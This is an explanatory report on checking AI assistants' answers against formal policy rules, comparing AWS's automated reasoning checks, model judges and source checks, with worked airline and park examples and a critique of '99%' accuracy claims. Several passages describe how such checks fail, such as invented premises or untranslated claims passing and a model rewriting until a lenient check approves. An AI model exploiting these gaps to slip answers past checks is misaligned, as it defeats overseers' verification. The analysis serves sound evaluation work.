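The accuracy of Catala code depends on the people who write it, and Merigoux and colleagues recommend that a programmer and a lawyer write it together. In their work on French family benefits, they found a bug in an existing implementation. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) identifies the bug as a rule missing from OpenFisca, a software model of French taxes and benefits. Language models can also write Catala. *Closing the Loop* (2026) cites a test in which 88.8% of GPT-4.1's code for French tax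 law was syntactically valid, but valid code can still encode the wrong rule.

### Translating there and back

An organisation rarely has a correct formal version of its policy to compare with the software's. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, a Stanford University study by Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, tested a method that doesn't need one. A language model translates a rule into logic, translates the formula back into English, and then translates that English into logic again. A solver looks for any case in which the two formulas differ. If there is none, they are equivalent.

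When the versions differ, a model compares them to find the step that changed the meaning. The system redoes that step and the ones after it, for up to three rounds. The researchers tried this on 150 Texas traffic rules and 77 wildlife rules, using a vocabulary of variables they had prepared in advance.

| Models | Traffic, before repair | Traffic, after | Wildlife, before | Wildlife, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
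| Claude Opus 4.6 for everything | 44.7% | 85.3% | 62.3% | 85.7% |
| GPT-5.2 for everything | 61.3% | 82.7% | 66.2% | 77.9% |
| GPT-5.2, with Claude finding the faulty step | 61.3% | 90.7% | 66.2% | 94.7% |

The figures are the shares of rules whose two formulas were equivalent. GPT-5.2 did worse alone because it nearly always identified the first step as the faulty one. Most of that bias came from prompting it to examine the steps in order.

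Equivalence doesn't prove that a formula matches the original. If the first translation of clause C omitted "does not travel", the English version would omit it too, and so would the second formula, so the two formulas would be equivalent but both wrong. Across all the methods tested, a separate language model judged that the meaning had drifted in 16.2% of the rules that passed and 28.1% of those that failed. Passing is therefore useful but fairly weak evidence. The drift figures are also noisy because the judging model tends to rely on shared words.

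Exceptions caused trouble here too, as one of the four recurring patterns in the 26 rules that no repair method could fix. In an invented example, "drivers need not signal in a car park" might become "drivers do not signal in a car park", and then a ban. Amrollahi and colleagues also translated each rule separately, so their test can't show whether a general rule and a distant exception are consistent. To check that, an organisation still needs to search the whole policy for contradictions.

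### Assumptions that nobody wrote down

Even a faithful translation can give results that most readers would reject, because people fill gaps in a text without noticing. If the airline denied a passenger boarding and then carried her on its next flight, most readers would assume she doesn't also get a refund, but clause B as a formal rule gives her one.

Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues measured how common such gaps are in contracts in *Know Your Limits*, a study led from the University of California, Santa Cruz, with co-authors at Stanford. They used ContractNLI, a collection of statements about real confidentiality agreements, with labels for whether each agreement supports the statement, contradicts it or leaves it open. They relabelled 400 or 500 examples (the paper gives both figures) by strict logic, moving 71 from "supported" to "open" and only 14 the other way. The paper's totals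 suggest that roughly a third of the originally supported statements needed an assumption missing from the text.

In one example, a contract restricts information to "the purpose for which it was disclosed". This forbids using the information for a purpose outside the agreement only if the agreement defines the purpose of disclosure, though it may seem to forbid such use either way. Two trained annotators disagreed on 19% of the labels, mostly about whether a statement was supported or open, so there may be no agreed standard for a translator to meet.

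Having a language model supply the missing assumptions doesn't solve the problem. Wang and colleagues told five models to write their assumptions as explicit formulas, and the models omitted some necessary ones and invented others. For a clause about returning materials on request, one translation added permissions and continuing obligations that weren't in the contract. With four of the five models, translating the text and running a solver gave fewer right labels than asking the model directly. The exception was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which got 74.5% right with the solver and 63.1% when asked directly.

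Claude did better still, at 83.0%, when it wrote the formulas and judged them itself. But the models' results often differed from the solver's on the same formulas, in 15.3% of cases for one model and 52.5% for another, so an organisation that wants the guarantee of a solver has to run the solver.

Wang and colleagues propose, as future work, giving the decision to a lawyer. When a conclusion doesn't follow, a solver can find the smallest set of extra assumptions that would make it follow, and the lawyer accepts or rejects them. For clause B, the airline's lawyer might have to decide only whether "denied boarding" includes passengers who took a later flight. This should take much less time than listing every background assumption in advance.

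### Words such as "reasonable"

Some terms are hard to translate into formal rules even when everyone's assumptions are explicit. Suppose the airline adds a promise to repay "reasonable" meal costs during a delay. It could set a limit of €25, which a solver can easily test, but that would be a new rule. The airline would then refuse a €26 claim at an airport where every meal costs €30, and accept a €25 claim for sweets. What counts as reasonable depends on the delay, the airport and the passenger, and nobody can list all the relevant circumstances in advance.

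The airline could instead create a true-or-false variable, `isMealCostReasonable`, and a rule that reasonable costs are repayable. The rule is faithful to the clause, but the solver's proof adds almost nothing because the variable's value decides the answer. If a language model sets that value, the answer depends on the model's judgement as much as it would in a source check.

Supporters of formal rules mostly accept this and limit their claims. Merigoux and colleagues restrict Catala to areas such as taxes, pensions and family benefits, where the law largely describes a calculation. AWS likewise lists "Refunds are handled on a case-by-case basis" as a poor sentence to extract rules from. But according to *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, work on French housing benefits uncovered small choices of interpretation even in law that largely describes a calculation.

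*Machina Pauliana* (2026) deals with vaguer law, the Dutch rules for undoing transactions that harm creditors in an insolvency. People wrote the rules in Catala, and a language model supplies only the inputs, including those that require judgement. Keeping these judgements separate from the rules lets someone review them, though it doesn't make them more reliable. The airline could also separate judgement from its rules by letting only an employee set `isMealCostReasonable`, while the solver handles the delay, the deadline and whether the passenger travelled.

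## Checking an answer against the formal rules

Once the airline has a policy model it trusts, it can check answers. An and colleagues write M for the policy model, P for the premises and C for the conclusion, the claim being tested.

### From a conversation to premises and a claim

Most premises come from the question, and the claim usually comes from the answer. Suppose the passenger turned away at the gate writes ten days later, and the assistant replies, "Yes, you are entitled to a refund." Using the variables from the airline's corrected rules, the translation could be:

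```
P: (and didFlightOperate (not didPassengerTravel)
        wasDeniedBoarding (= daysSinceDeparture 10))
C: isRefundEligible
```

If the answer contains several claims, the translation gives several pairs of P and C, and the solver tests each pair separately.

Answers can add premises too. An and colleagues give the example "Since you have at least $50, you can enter the park", which becomes the premise that the visitor has at least $50 and the conclusion that she may enter. An answer can therefore state its own conditions. For example, "You are entitled to a refund if you claim within 60 days" adds to P the premise that the customer claims within 60 days, and the refund then follows from the rules.

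But the same feature lets invented facts pass the check. Suppose the passenger gave no date and the model writes, "Since you are still within the 60 days, you are entitled to a refund." The invented fact becomes a premise, and the solver treats it as true. To catch this, the airline would have to compare the premises with its booking records or with what the passenger wrote.

### The four verdicts

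X ⊨ Y means that Y is true in every case in which X is true. The solver looks for cases that make a set of formulas all true at once, and it gives the first of these verdicts whose condition holds:

| Verdict | Condition | What the solver finds | Example: the answer promises a refund to a passenger denied boarding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | M ⊨ ¬P | No case fits the rules and premises | She writes that the delay was three hours, then that it was six |
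| Invalid | M ∧ P ⊨ ¬C | No case fits the rules, premises and claim | She claims on day 61 |
| Valid | M ∧ P ⊨ C | No case fits the rules, premises and opposite of the claim | She claims on day 10 |
| Satisfiable | Neither C nor ¬C follows | Some cases fit the claim and others fit its opposite | She gives no date |

The test for Impossible has to come first because a contradiction can be used to prove anything. Under the airline's uncorrected versions of clauses A and B, no case fits the passenger at the gate, so without this test the solver could prove both "a refund is due" and "no refund is due".

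Each verdict comes with evidence. For Valid and Invalid, the evidence is the rules that prove or contradict the claim, and a different theorem prover can confirm the result. For Satisfiable, it is two cases, one in which the claim is true and one in which it is false. For the passenger who gave no date, the two cases might differ only in the number of days, so the airline would know what to ask her.

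Invalid is easy to confuse with Satisfiable. AWS's *Validate your Automated Reasoning policy test results* illustrates Invalid with an answer that someone with three months' service gets parental leave, when the policy grants it after a year. But a rule granting leave after a year doesn't by itself deny leave to newer employees, so under the condition in the table the verdict is Satisfiable unless another rule denies them leave.

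### Text that doesn't reach a verdict

Three other findings mean that the solver couldn't test some or all of the text.

- Translation ambiguous: the translating models disagree about the meaning. "Can they take leave?" causes this if nothing identifies "they". The finding shows two competing translations and a case that fits one but not the other.
- No translations: the policy model has no variables for some or all of the text. A question about the weather put to a staff-leave policy gets this finding.
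- Too complex: the text or its translation is too long, or the solver would take too long. A reply with hundreds of connected claims about benefits could cause this.

Part of an answer can be untranslatable while the rest is Valid. If the airline's assistant promises the passenger a refund and a taxi home, the refund promise can be Valid even though the rules have no variable for taxis. In an example from AWS's documentation, a student claims the right to hand in homework late on the strength of a fake doctor's note. That claim might pass as Valid if no variable records whether a note is genuine.

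AWS's overall result is the worst finding, ranked from worst to best as ambiguous, Impossible, Invalid, Satisfiable, Valid. That ranking doesn't include untranslated text, so an application that reads only the overall result could approve the taxi promise. AWS advises treating untranslated text as a warning.

### The senior at the park

An and colleagues' main example shows why a solver can help even when the policy is short. A park has these rules:

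- Admission costs $50, or 75% of that in the low season.
- Visitors over 65 get a 40% discount. Any discount adds a $10 processing fee.
- Visitors can pay up to half of the final admission in credits, each worth $1. Credits cost $0.60 each and come in fives.
- If a visitor uses credits, the discount can't exceed 25%.
- A 10% tax applies to the final expense.

A senior with $35.40 asks whether she can visit in the low season. The chatbot answers, "No, $35.40 is not enough."

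| Step | No credits | 15 credits |
|---|---|---|
| Low-season price | $37.50 | $37.50 |
| After the senior discount | $22.50 (40% off) | $28.125 (25% off) |
| With the processing fee | $32.50 | $38.125 |
| What she spends before tax | $32.50 in cash | $9 on credits and $23.125 in cash, or $32.125 |
| With 10% tax | $35.75 | $35.3375 |

Without credits she is 35 cents short, but with 15 credits she can get in with about six cents to spare. No other number of credits works. If she uses any credits, she loses a $5.625 discount, and each credit saves only $0.40, so ten credits save too little, and twenty would exceed half of the $38.125 admission.

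The translation has three premises (she is a senior, it is the low season, and she has $35.40) and the claim that she can't enter. The solver finds a case where she buys 15 credits and enters, and another where she buys none and can't enter. The verdict is therefore Satisfiable, and the answer doesn't pass.

The chatbot's answer is Satisfiable rather than Invalid, even though it is wrong in ordinary English, because the variable `isEntryAllowed` describes a single case with a fixed number of credits. When she says "Can I visit?", she is asking whether there is any way for her to get in. AWS's rules can't use "there exists", so the solver treats her choice about credits as a missing fact. The answer "Yes, you can" would also be Satisfiable for the same reason. An answer would have to mention the 15 credits to be Valid.

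An and colleagues also gave the policy, the question and the answer to Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 and asked whether the answer was valid. Both models wrongly approved it. They calculated $35.75 correctly, then dismissed credits because a 25% discount is worse than 40%, without working out the price with credits. Those models date from 2025, and current ones may well get this right. The solver has the advantage of covering every possible number of credits, without having to guess which to try.

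### Redundant translation

The solver can't detect that a translation has the wrong meaning. To reduce this risk, three language models translate each exchange separately, and a solver compares their translations. Comparing the text wouldn't be enough, because `(> tenureMonths 12)` and `(>= tenureMonths 13)` look different but are equivalent for whole numbers.

The confidence in a pair of premises and conclusion is the share of translations T that support it:

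$$\text{conf}(P,C)=\frac{\left|\{\,T : T\models(P\Rightarrow C)\ \text{and}\ T\not\models\neg P\,\}\right|}{\text{number of translations}}$$

The first condition requires "if P, then C" to follow from the translation. The second excludes translations that contradict P, since "if P, then C" is trivially true whenever P is false.

If all three models translate the park answer as "she can't enter", the confidence is 3/3. If one of them writes "she can enter", the system returns two pairs, with confidences of 2/3 and 1/3. The default threshold in An and colleagues' system is 3/3, so the finding is ambiguous if even one model's translation differs.

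They measured the effect on 563 questions and answers about written policies, checking each one three times. No one had corrected the policy models.

| Agreement required | Right answers passed (of 1,131) | False approvals (of 558) |
|---|---|---|
| One translation only | 317 (28.0%) | 27 (4.8%) |
| Two of three | 191 (16.9%) | 14 (2.5%) |
| All three | 169 (14.9%) | 10 (1.8%) |

Requiring all three to agree removed 17 of the 27 false approvals, but much of that reduction came from approving fewer answers. The requirement also removed almost half of the correct approvals, so the share of approvals that were wrong fell only from 7.8% to 5.6%.

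AWS advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" in *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) and repeats the 99% in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026). In An and colleagues' test, however, the strictest setting passed about one correct response in seven. Their figure over 99% is for soundness, which is one minus the share of all checked answers that were falsely approved, so a check that rejected everything would score 100%.

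Agreement also can't expose a mistake that all three models make. If the description of `daysSinceDeparture` is vague, they may all count from the day the passenger bought her ticket. Disagreement is probably more informative, because it often points to unclear wording. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) presents a system that formalises a requirement several times and, if the versions keep differing, uses a solver to find a case where they give different results. A person can then clarify the text.

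### Training a better translator

Calling three large models for every answer is slow, which is one reason to train a small model for the job. Hou, Erata and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B, which has about 7 billion parameters, to do this in *Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization*. Three of the four researchers work at AWS.

They had Claude Sonnet 3.7 translate each training example ten times and used the solver Z3 to group equivalent translations. They measured disagreement by the entropy of the groups:

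$$\text{SE}=-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Here p_i is the probability of group i. The entropy is 0.33 if nine of ten equally weighted translations agree, and 0.69 if they split five and five. For examples with low entropy, the researchers trained the small model on a translation from the largest group. For medium entropy, Claude chose between the two largest groups. For high entropy, the researchers merged the top two translations or dropped the example.

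The test used FOLIO, a set of logic problems in everyday English, and counted a translation as right only if Z3 found it equivalent to the reference formula.

| Model | Right on the first try | Right at least once in ten tries |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 15.6% | 21.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained without sorting by entropy | 39.9% | 50.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained with sorting | 44.1% | 55.2% |
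| Qwen3-14B, untrained | 42.7% | 42.7% |

Training nearly tripled the small model's first-try accuracy, but a newer model twice its size did almost as well without that training. An assistant can't use the right-hand column directly, because it has no reference formula for picking the correct translation out of ten. Hou and colleagues don't report Claude's own accuracy on this test, so it isn't clear how much less accurate the small model was. The small model was faster, with a median time of 4.0 seconds against Claude's 16.7.

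In a separate test on FOLIO by Hou and colleagues, the trained model produced ten translations of each problem. Choosing one at random was right 24.1% of the time, and choosing from the largest group that agreed was right 25.9% of the time, so agreement helped very little. It should help more in AWS's check, which compares different models and gives a verdict only if enough of them agree. FOLIO is probably also harder, since its problems include general statements about everyone or everything, while AWS's translations describe one case. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that the most common translation is right.

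### Documented limits and later changes

Besides its restriction to the policy's variables and its inability to detect off-topic answers, AWS documents several practical limits:

- The check supports only US English.
- It can't check an answer while the model is still writing it.
- It reports findings but doesn't block anything. The organisation's own software has to decide what to do with a bad answer.
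- It doesn't detect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to the model in its input.
- More variables make it slower, and exponents or irrational numbers may make it time out.
- AWS charges for every request, even when the result is ambiguous.

An and colleagues report an average delay of 5 to 15 seconds per question and answer, which they attribute to redundant translation. The check can't start until the model has finished writing its answer, so a customer has to wait for both. That may be acceptable for a refund decision but would be irritating in ordinary chat.

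In June 2026 AWS added a tool for reducing ambiguous findings. AWS says the tool automatically refines the descriptions and types of variables. This could reduce the number of correct answers that fail because the models disagree. But a refined description can also lead all three models to the same wrong meaning, so someone should review the changes.

AWS has since applied automated reasoning to AI agents, which take actions as well as write answers. It announced a preview of a service called Greenlight on 1 December 2026, as Wheatley reports in *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (2026). Unlike the answer check, Greenlight blocks actions that break a company's rules, according to Pogorelec's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026). Actions should be easier to check than answers in some ways, because there is usually less ordinary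 language to translate. For example, an agent normally issues a refund by calling a program with a booking number and an amount.

### Giving the policy to a model as a prompt

A simpler design uses a language model instead of the solver to judge the answer. An and colleagues' prompt for this defines the seven findings, gives an example of each, and supplies the policy document, the question and the answer. The model picks one finding and briefly explains it.

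They also tried putting the formal rules in the prompt. In each version, three judgements had to agree before an answer passed.

| Material in the prompt | Right answers passed (of 1,047) | False approvals (of 519) |
|---|---|---|
| Document | 304 | 26 |
| Formal rules | 259 | 18 |
| Both | 358 | 37 |

The rules alone made the judge stricter, and adding them to the document made it more lenient. In all three versions, between 6% and 10% of the approved answers were wrong, so formal rules seem to be of limited use without a solver to apply them. *VERAFI* (2025) puts formal rules in a financial assistant's prompt to guide its reasoning before it answers. This may improve the answers, but it doesn't prove that any of them follow from the rules.

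*Policy-as-Skill* (2026) argues more generally against treating a prompt as an enforceable control. The airline can write "clause B overrides clause A" in a prompt, but no software guarantees that the model will apply that rule.

*Position* (2026) argues for solvers on the grounds that a model that judges answers will sometimes approve bad ones, however well it is trained, while a sound solver never approves a formula that doesn't follow from the rules. The paper extends this argument to systems in which a language model first translates ordinary text for the solver, but the solver's guarantee doesn't cover the translation. *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026), a survey of such translation, calls checking a translation's meaning an open challenge. Whether a solver is safer than a prompt therefore depends on whether models make fewer mistakes translating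 a case than deciding it.

### Having the solver work out the answer

IBM researchers compared those two tasks in *Policy-as-logic for robust reasoning over rules*. Their solver computes the answer instead of checking one that a model wrote. Claude Opus 4.7 first translates the policy into an answer set program and lists the facts the program needs. For each question, a second model fills in those facts without reading the policy. Ordinary software then passes the facts to the solver, which derives the decision.

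The researchers compared this with putting the whole policy in a prompt. They also had a model reword each question in six ways, for example by adding distractions or making the customer sound frustrated. The results for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, were:

| Task | Prompt | Logic | Prompt, reworded questions | Logic, reworded questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline baggage fees | 38% | 100% | 27% | 98% |
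| Income tax | 7% | 31% | 0% | 29% |
| Basketball salary rules | 25% | 48% | 22% | 46% |
| Workplace conduct | 95% | 96% | 94% | 93% |

The logic version was far better on baggage fees, and rewording hardly affected it. It also used about a tenth as many tokens there, because the second model read a short list of facts instead of the full policy. Another approach, policy-as-code, has a model write a program to work out the answer. The cited results for it on baggage fees are at most 44%, but they come from other teams using other models.

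The comparison probably understates how well prompting can work. The prompted replies averaged 63 tokens for baggage fees and 28 for income tax, which leaves almost no room to write out a calculation. The study also didn't test the leading commercial models as prompted judges. A strong model that worked through the fees step by step might close much of the gap.

The tax results show a different limit. All four models in the study scored exactly 31% with the logic version, even though they varied widely in size and ability. All four used the same program, and the researchers acknowledge that some of their programs have gaps. The program most likely lacked rules needed for most of the questions, in which case a better model for extracting facts wouldn't help. The baggage fee program seems to have been complete, and the model mattered more there. The small Granite-4.1 8B scored 61%, while the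 others scored 94% or more.

The baggage policy also allowed more than one answer to some questions. For 94 of the 300, the solver found two or three possible fees, depending on which bag travelled free. The researchers added an instruction to choose the lowest. A real airline would have to make that choice itself, since the choice affects what the customer pays.

Logic gave no advantage on workplace conduct. Rules such as "Do not work under the influence of drugs or alcohol" require hardly any inference once the facts are known, so the result depends on the model's judgement in either design.

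Other systems divide that judgement into smaller parts. *PolicyGuard* (2026) reviews confidentiality agreements against a company's preferred terms. It turns each condition into a true-or-false question, has a model answer it from retrieved parts of the contract, and combines the answers with fixed logical rules. This combines the two pipelines, taking the facts from retrieved passages and the decision from formal rules, but a failed search can then produce a wrong fact. *SCOPE* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) similarly combines narrow questions for small models with ordinary code. It searches for cases where the resulting program departs from the policy and uses them to improve the program. It had the highest average accuracy in the paper's comparison with methods such as prompt optimisation.

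*PolicyLLM*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, turns a policy into decision graphs, which work like flowcharts, and uses Z3 to validate them. It then applies the graphs to a model's answers and records each decision in a log designed to reveal later tampering. On a test of policy compliance, it had the best results of ten methods, with a recall of 0.72 and a precision of 0.77, meaning that it missed 28% of what it should have found and that 23% of what it reported was wrong. On a separate test of hallucination, it produced no ungrounded claims, while the rates for the other methods ranged from 0.20 to 0.55. According to the paper, this result is specific to the benchmark and doesn't guarantee the same performance in use.

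## What each check catches and misses on the same answers

An answer can pass a source check and fail a rule check, or the reverse. The table below shows the results of both checks on six answers from the airline's assistant, assuming that the source check always judges support correctly and that every translation into logic is right. In every case, the airline denied the passenger boarding and the flight left without her.

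| Passenger's case | Answer | Source check | Rule check | Is the answer right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks on day 10; search found A, B and D | "You are entitled to a refund, because we denied you boarding and you asked within 60 days." | Pass | Valid | Yes |
| Gives no date; search found A, B and D | "Yes, you are entitled to a refund." | Pass | Satisfiable | Only if she claims by day 60 |
| Asks on day 10; search found only A | "No refund is due, because the flight operated and you did not travel." | Pass | Invalid | No |
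| Asks on day 10; search found only A | "Yes, you are entitled to a refund." | Fail | Valid | Yes |
| Asks on day 10; search found A, B and D | "You are entitled to a refund, and you can use our lounge today." | Fail | Valid for the refund; lounge not tested | Only about the refund |
| Asks on day 45; the airline has cut the deadline to 30 days but updated neither the document nor the rules | "Yes, you are entitled to a refund." | Pass | Valid | No |

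The "yes" to the passenger who gave no date passes the source check even though it leaves out the deadline. It assumes she has met the deadline, and AWS lists finding unstated assumptions like this among the rule check's uses. But if she is writing on day 10 and hasn't said so, the rule check has held back a correct answer.

The wrong "no" is the clearest argument for formal rules, because the policy model contains clause B even though the search missed it. The verdict still depends on what the passenger wrote. If she wrote only that she didn't travel, the rules wouldn't settle her case and the "no" would be Satisfiable instead of Invalid, though it wouldn't pass with either verdict.

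The lounge promise gets past the rule check, as the taxi promise did, because the policy model has no variable for it. The airline could add one for lounges, but not for every benefit that a language model might invent. A source check doesn't need a variable for each benefit, because it treats any claim missing from the passages as unsupported.

Neither check catches the outdated deadline, because both compare the answer with what the airline last approved. If the airline had updated the document but not the rules, the source check would fail the answer and the rule check would pass it. That disagreement could at least alert the airline that its rules no longer match its document.

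### A comparison on 563 answers

An and colleagues compared the rule check with several rivals on the same 563 answers that they used to test redundant translation. They made these from ConditionalQA, a set of questions about policy documents in which many answers are right only under certain conditions. Suppose the right answer is "Yes, if you claim within 60 days." Deleting the condition leaves a "yes" that is only Satisfiable. Changing "yes" to "no" and keeping the condition makes the answer Invalid. With alterations of this kind, the test set had:

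- 377 right answers
- 112 Invalid answers
- 56 Satisfiable answers
- 4 Impossible answers, made by merging a "yes" and a "no" with their conditions
- 14 answers to questions that the documents don't settle

The last four groups contain 186 answers that shouldn't pass. All of them are called "wrong" here, including those that only lack a condition. Each method checked every answer three times, so it made 1,131 decisions on right answers and 558 on wrong ones.

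The competing methods included MiniCheck, RefChecker, three prompts from FACTS Grounding, and model judges with the policy in their prompts. SelfCheckGPT checks whether an answer is consistent with other responses a model generates. LINC translates the document and the answer into logic again for every question, then runs a theorem prover.

| Method | Right answers passed (of 1,131) | False approvals (of 558) | Share of approvals that were wrong | Soundness |
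|---|---|---|---|---|
| LINC | 75 (6.6%) | 1 | 1.3% | 99.9% |
| AWS's rule check | 169 (14.9%) | 10 | 5.6% | 99.4% |
| Model judge, three agreeing judgements | 366 (32.4%) | 30 | 7.6% | 98.2% |
| Model judge, one judgement with extended thinking | 622 (55.0%) | 49 | 7.3% | 97.1% |
| FACTS Grounding, span-level prompt | 798 (70.6%) | 85 | 9.6% | 95.0% |
| FACTS Grounding, JSON prompt | 797 (70.5%) | 92 | 10.3% | 94.6% |
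| SelfCheckGPT | 976 (86.3%) | 118 | 10.8% | 93.0% |
| RefChecker | 860 (76.0%) | 137 | 13.7% | 91.9% |
| MiniCheck | 954 (84.4%) | 195 | 17.0% | 88.5% |
| FACTS Grounding, whole-response prompt | 991 (87.6%) | 274 | 21.7% | 83.8% |

Only LINC and the rule check reached An and colleagues' target of 99% soundness. LINC is hardly usable, though, because it gave no verdict in 696 of the 1,689 decisions, compared with five for the rule check.

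The judge with extended thinking, a single Claude Sonnet 4.5, is probably the strongest alternative to the rule check. It passed more than three and a half times as many right answers, and only a slightly larger share of its approvals were wrong (7.3% against 5.6%). *Position* argues that even a strong model judge doesn't make a solver unnecessary, because strong learned judges still accept too many wrong answers to keep violations below 1%. This judge passed 8.8% of the wrong answers, but the rule check also exceeded the 1% limit, passing 1.8%.

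The choice of prompt made a large difference among the source checks. All three FACTS prompts ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the whole-response prompt passed 49% of the wrong answers, while the span-level prompt passed 15%. The rankings also depend heavily on the test. SelfCheckGPT had the highest overall accuracy on these answers and rejected 79% of the wrong ones, but it caught only 14.3% of the hallucinated answers in Wizwand's figures.

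An and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 3.7 revise each rejected answer for up to ten rounds, using feedback from the method that rejected it. The share of answers that passed rose from 10.5% to 23.6% with the rule check, and from 38.7% to 100% with the span-level FACTS prompt. The FACTS prompt passed answers to all 14 questions that the documents don't settle, while the rule check passed an answer to only one. Some of those 14 answers may have honestly said that the document doesn't settle the question, which a source check should pass. Still, a lenient check is a poor guide for repeated revision, because a model can keep rewriting until an answer passes.

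### Choosing a translation without a majority vote

The rule check gave its ten false approvals even though three translations had to agree each time. *Safe Autoformalization* (Acar and Goldweber, 2026), a study at AWS, examines the related problem of choosing among several formal versions of one requirement. Taking the most common version gave an unsafe formula for five of the 20 security requirements that experts reviewed. A formula that an organisation enforces is unsafe if it permits something the requirement forbids.

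Their alternative is to arrange the versions from strict to lenient. Take the requirement that all requests to a payment service must be authenticated. The strictest version demands certificates from both sides plus a signed token, another demands only the certificates, and the most lenient accepts any valid credential. A solver confirms which versions imply which others. The search starts from a strict version that a language model accepts as sufficient. At each step to a more lenient version, the model decides whether the extra cases it allows would still meet the requirement. If they wouldn't, the search stops following that path.

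Only a wrong "yes" from the model can let a violation through, because a wrong "no" just gives the organisation a stricter rule than it needs, which is inconvenient but safe. This method was safe in all 20 cases, though a further test on 152 requirements found at least three unsafe choices. A refund policy is harder to protect this way. An overly strict formula for who gets a refund avoids false promises, but it would wrongly refuse passengers if combined with a rule that everyone else gets nothing.

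### What "99%" means

Soundness depends on two things: how often a check approves an answer, and how often its approvals are wrong.

$$\text{soundness}=1-(\text{share of answers approved})\times(\text{share of approvals that are wrong})$$

The rule check approved 179 of 1,689 answers, or 10.6%, and 5.6% of those approvals were wrong. Wrong approvals therefore made up 0.6% of all answers, which gives a soundness of 99.4%. About a third of the answers were wrong, so a check that approved everything would score 67%. A check that approved nothing would score 100%, and one that approved 3% of answers at random would score about 99%.

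The rule check's ordinary accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right, was 42.4%. Approving every answer would have scored 67%.

AWS's advertised accuracy at detecting correct responses gives a different impression. *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025), the post that launched the service, advertises "provable assurance in detecting AI hallucinations" and up to 99% accuracy. In *A chat with Byron Cook on automated reasoning and trust in AI* (Werner, 2026), Cook, an Amazon vice president and one of An's co-authors, says the capability "can verify accuracy by up to 99%".

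A buyer would probably take these statements to mean that the check recognises nearly all correct answers, not 14.9% of them. "Up to" allows for lower results, and AWS may have had another test in mind, since its August 2025 announcements don't define accuracy and predate the first version of An and colleagues' paper by three months. But the figure in that paper closest to the advertised one is soundness. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026) calls the sacrifice of recall a significant pitfall, citing the 15.6% recall in An and colleagues' earlier version.

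An and colleagues chose to measure soundness, the chance that a request doesn't end in a wrong approval, rather than precision, the chance that an approved answer is right. Their customers run chatbots that handle thousands of conversations a day and wanted to know how often a request would lead to a wrong approval. The researchers acknowledge that soundness rewards abstention, so they report recall with it. They also argue that an answer that fails isn't wasted, because a model can revise it or an employee can take over.

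That is a sensible measure for an airline that wants to estimate its wrong approvals per day. It is less useful to a passenger, who reads only the answers that pass. It is also a poor way to compare checks, because the result depends on how often the assistant is wrong. A third of the test answers were wrong, which is far more than an airline would tolerate. If an assistant gave 1,000 answers of which 50 were wrong, and each method kept the same error rates, the results would be:

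| Method | Right answers passed (of 950) | Wrong answers passed (of 50) | Share of approvals that were wrong | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS's rule check | 142 | 0.9 | 0.6% | 99.9% |
| Model judge, three agreeing judgements | 307 | 2.7 | 0.9% | 99.7% |
| Model judge with extended thinking | 522 | 4.4 | 0.8% | 99.6% |
| FACTS Grounding, span-level prompt | 670 | 7.6 | 1.1% | 99.2% |
| SelfCheckGPT | 820 | 10.6 | 1.3% | 98.9% |

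Both model judges and the span-level FACTS prompt would exceed 99% soundness, although none did in the original test. The rule check would still make the fewest mistakes but would hold back 808 correct answers.

Compared with the rule check, the judge with extended thinking passes about 380 more right answers and 3.5 more wrong ones. The rule check is the better choice only if a wrong approval costs more than about 110 times as much as holding back a right answer. If each held-back right answer costs €3 in employee time, that threshold is about €330. A wrongly promised refund on a long-haul ticket could easily cost that much, but a wrong answer about a short flight might not.

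### Weaknesses of the test

An and colleagues acknowledge that answers altered by a fixed procedure may not resemble the mistakes models really make. The choice of alterations also matters, because removing or reversing conditions produces errors that a rule check is designed to find. None of the alterations adds an invented benefit such as the lounge, which a source check could catch but a rule check would not test.

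The test also leaves out the worst problem for source checks, which is a search that misses an exception. RefChecker and the model judges had the source document in their input, so they didn't depend on a search. In an assistant that checks answers against only a few retrieved passages, source checks would pass more wrong answers like the "no" based on clause A.

The methods were also built for different tasks. The test measures whether an answer follows logically from the policy, while a source check is only meant to check that the text supports it. A source check could reasonably pass a "yes" that leaves out a required condition, and 168 of the 558 decisions on wrong answers involved a missing condition. A source check that passed all 168 and made no other mistake would have a soundness of only 90.1%. The span-level FACTS prompt scored higher, so it must have rejected at least 83 of them.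 An and colleagues don't report results for each kind of wrong answer, so it's impossible to tell how much of the gap comes from the difference in tasks.

The test also put the rule check at a disadvantage because nobody had corrected its policy models. When people corrected the Ryanair rules, recall rose from 25% to 45.5%. Requiring translations to agree can't be the main reason for the low recall, since the rule check passed only 28% of the right answers in this test even with a single translation. Missing or badly translated rules are a likely cause.

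The numbers are also less certain than they would be with 1,689 separate answers, because the 1,689 decisions come from 563 answers checked three times each. The rule check's ten false approvals could involve as few as four different answers. If each method had made the same mistakes every time, 10 false approvals against 30 would amount to about three wrong answers against ten, out of 186, and that gap could be partly luck.

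Outsiders can't easily settle the matter because the altered data aren't public. All but one of the researchers work at AWS, which sells the rule check. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is also more than a year old. A current model would probably be better at both judging and translating, so it isn't clear which method would improve more.

### Grounded statements that break a rule

A statement can be true and fully supported but still be something the assistant shouldn't tell a particular customer. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi et al., 2026) describes a customer-support assistant for a referral programme, in which customers earn bonuses for inviting friends. When an invited friend asks a question, the customer records the assistant can look up may include the inviter's bonus, which the rules forbid revealing to the friend. If the assistant gives the amount accurately,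 a check that tests only whether the records support the answer would pass it.

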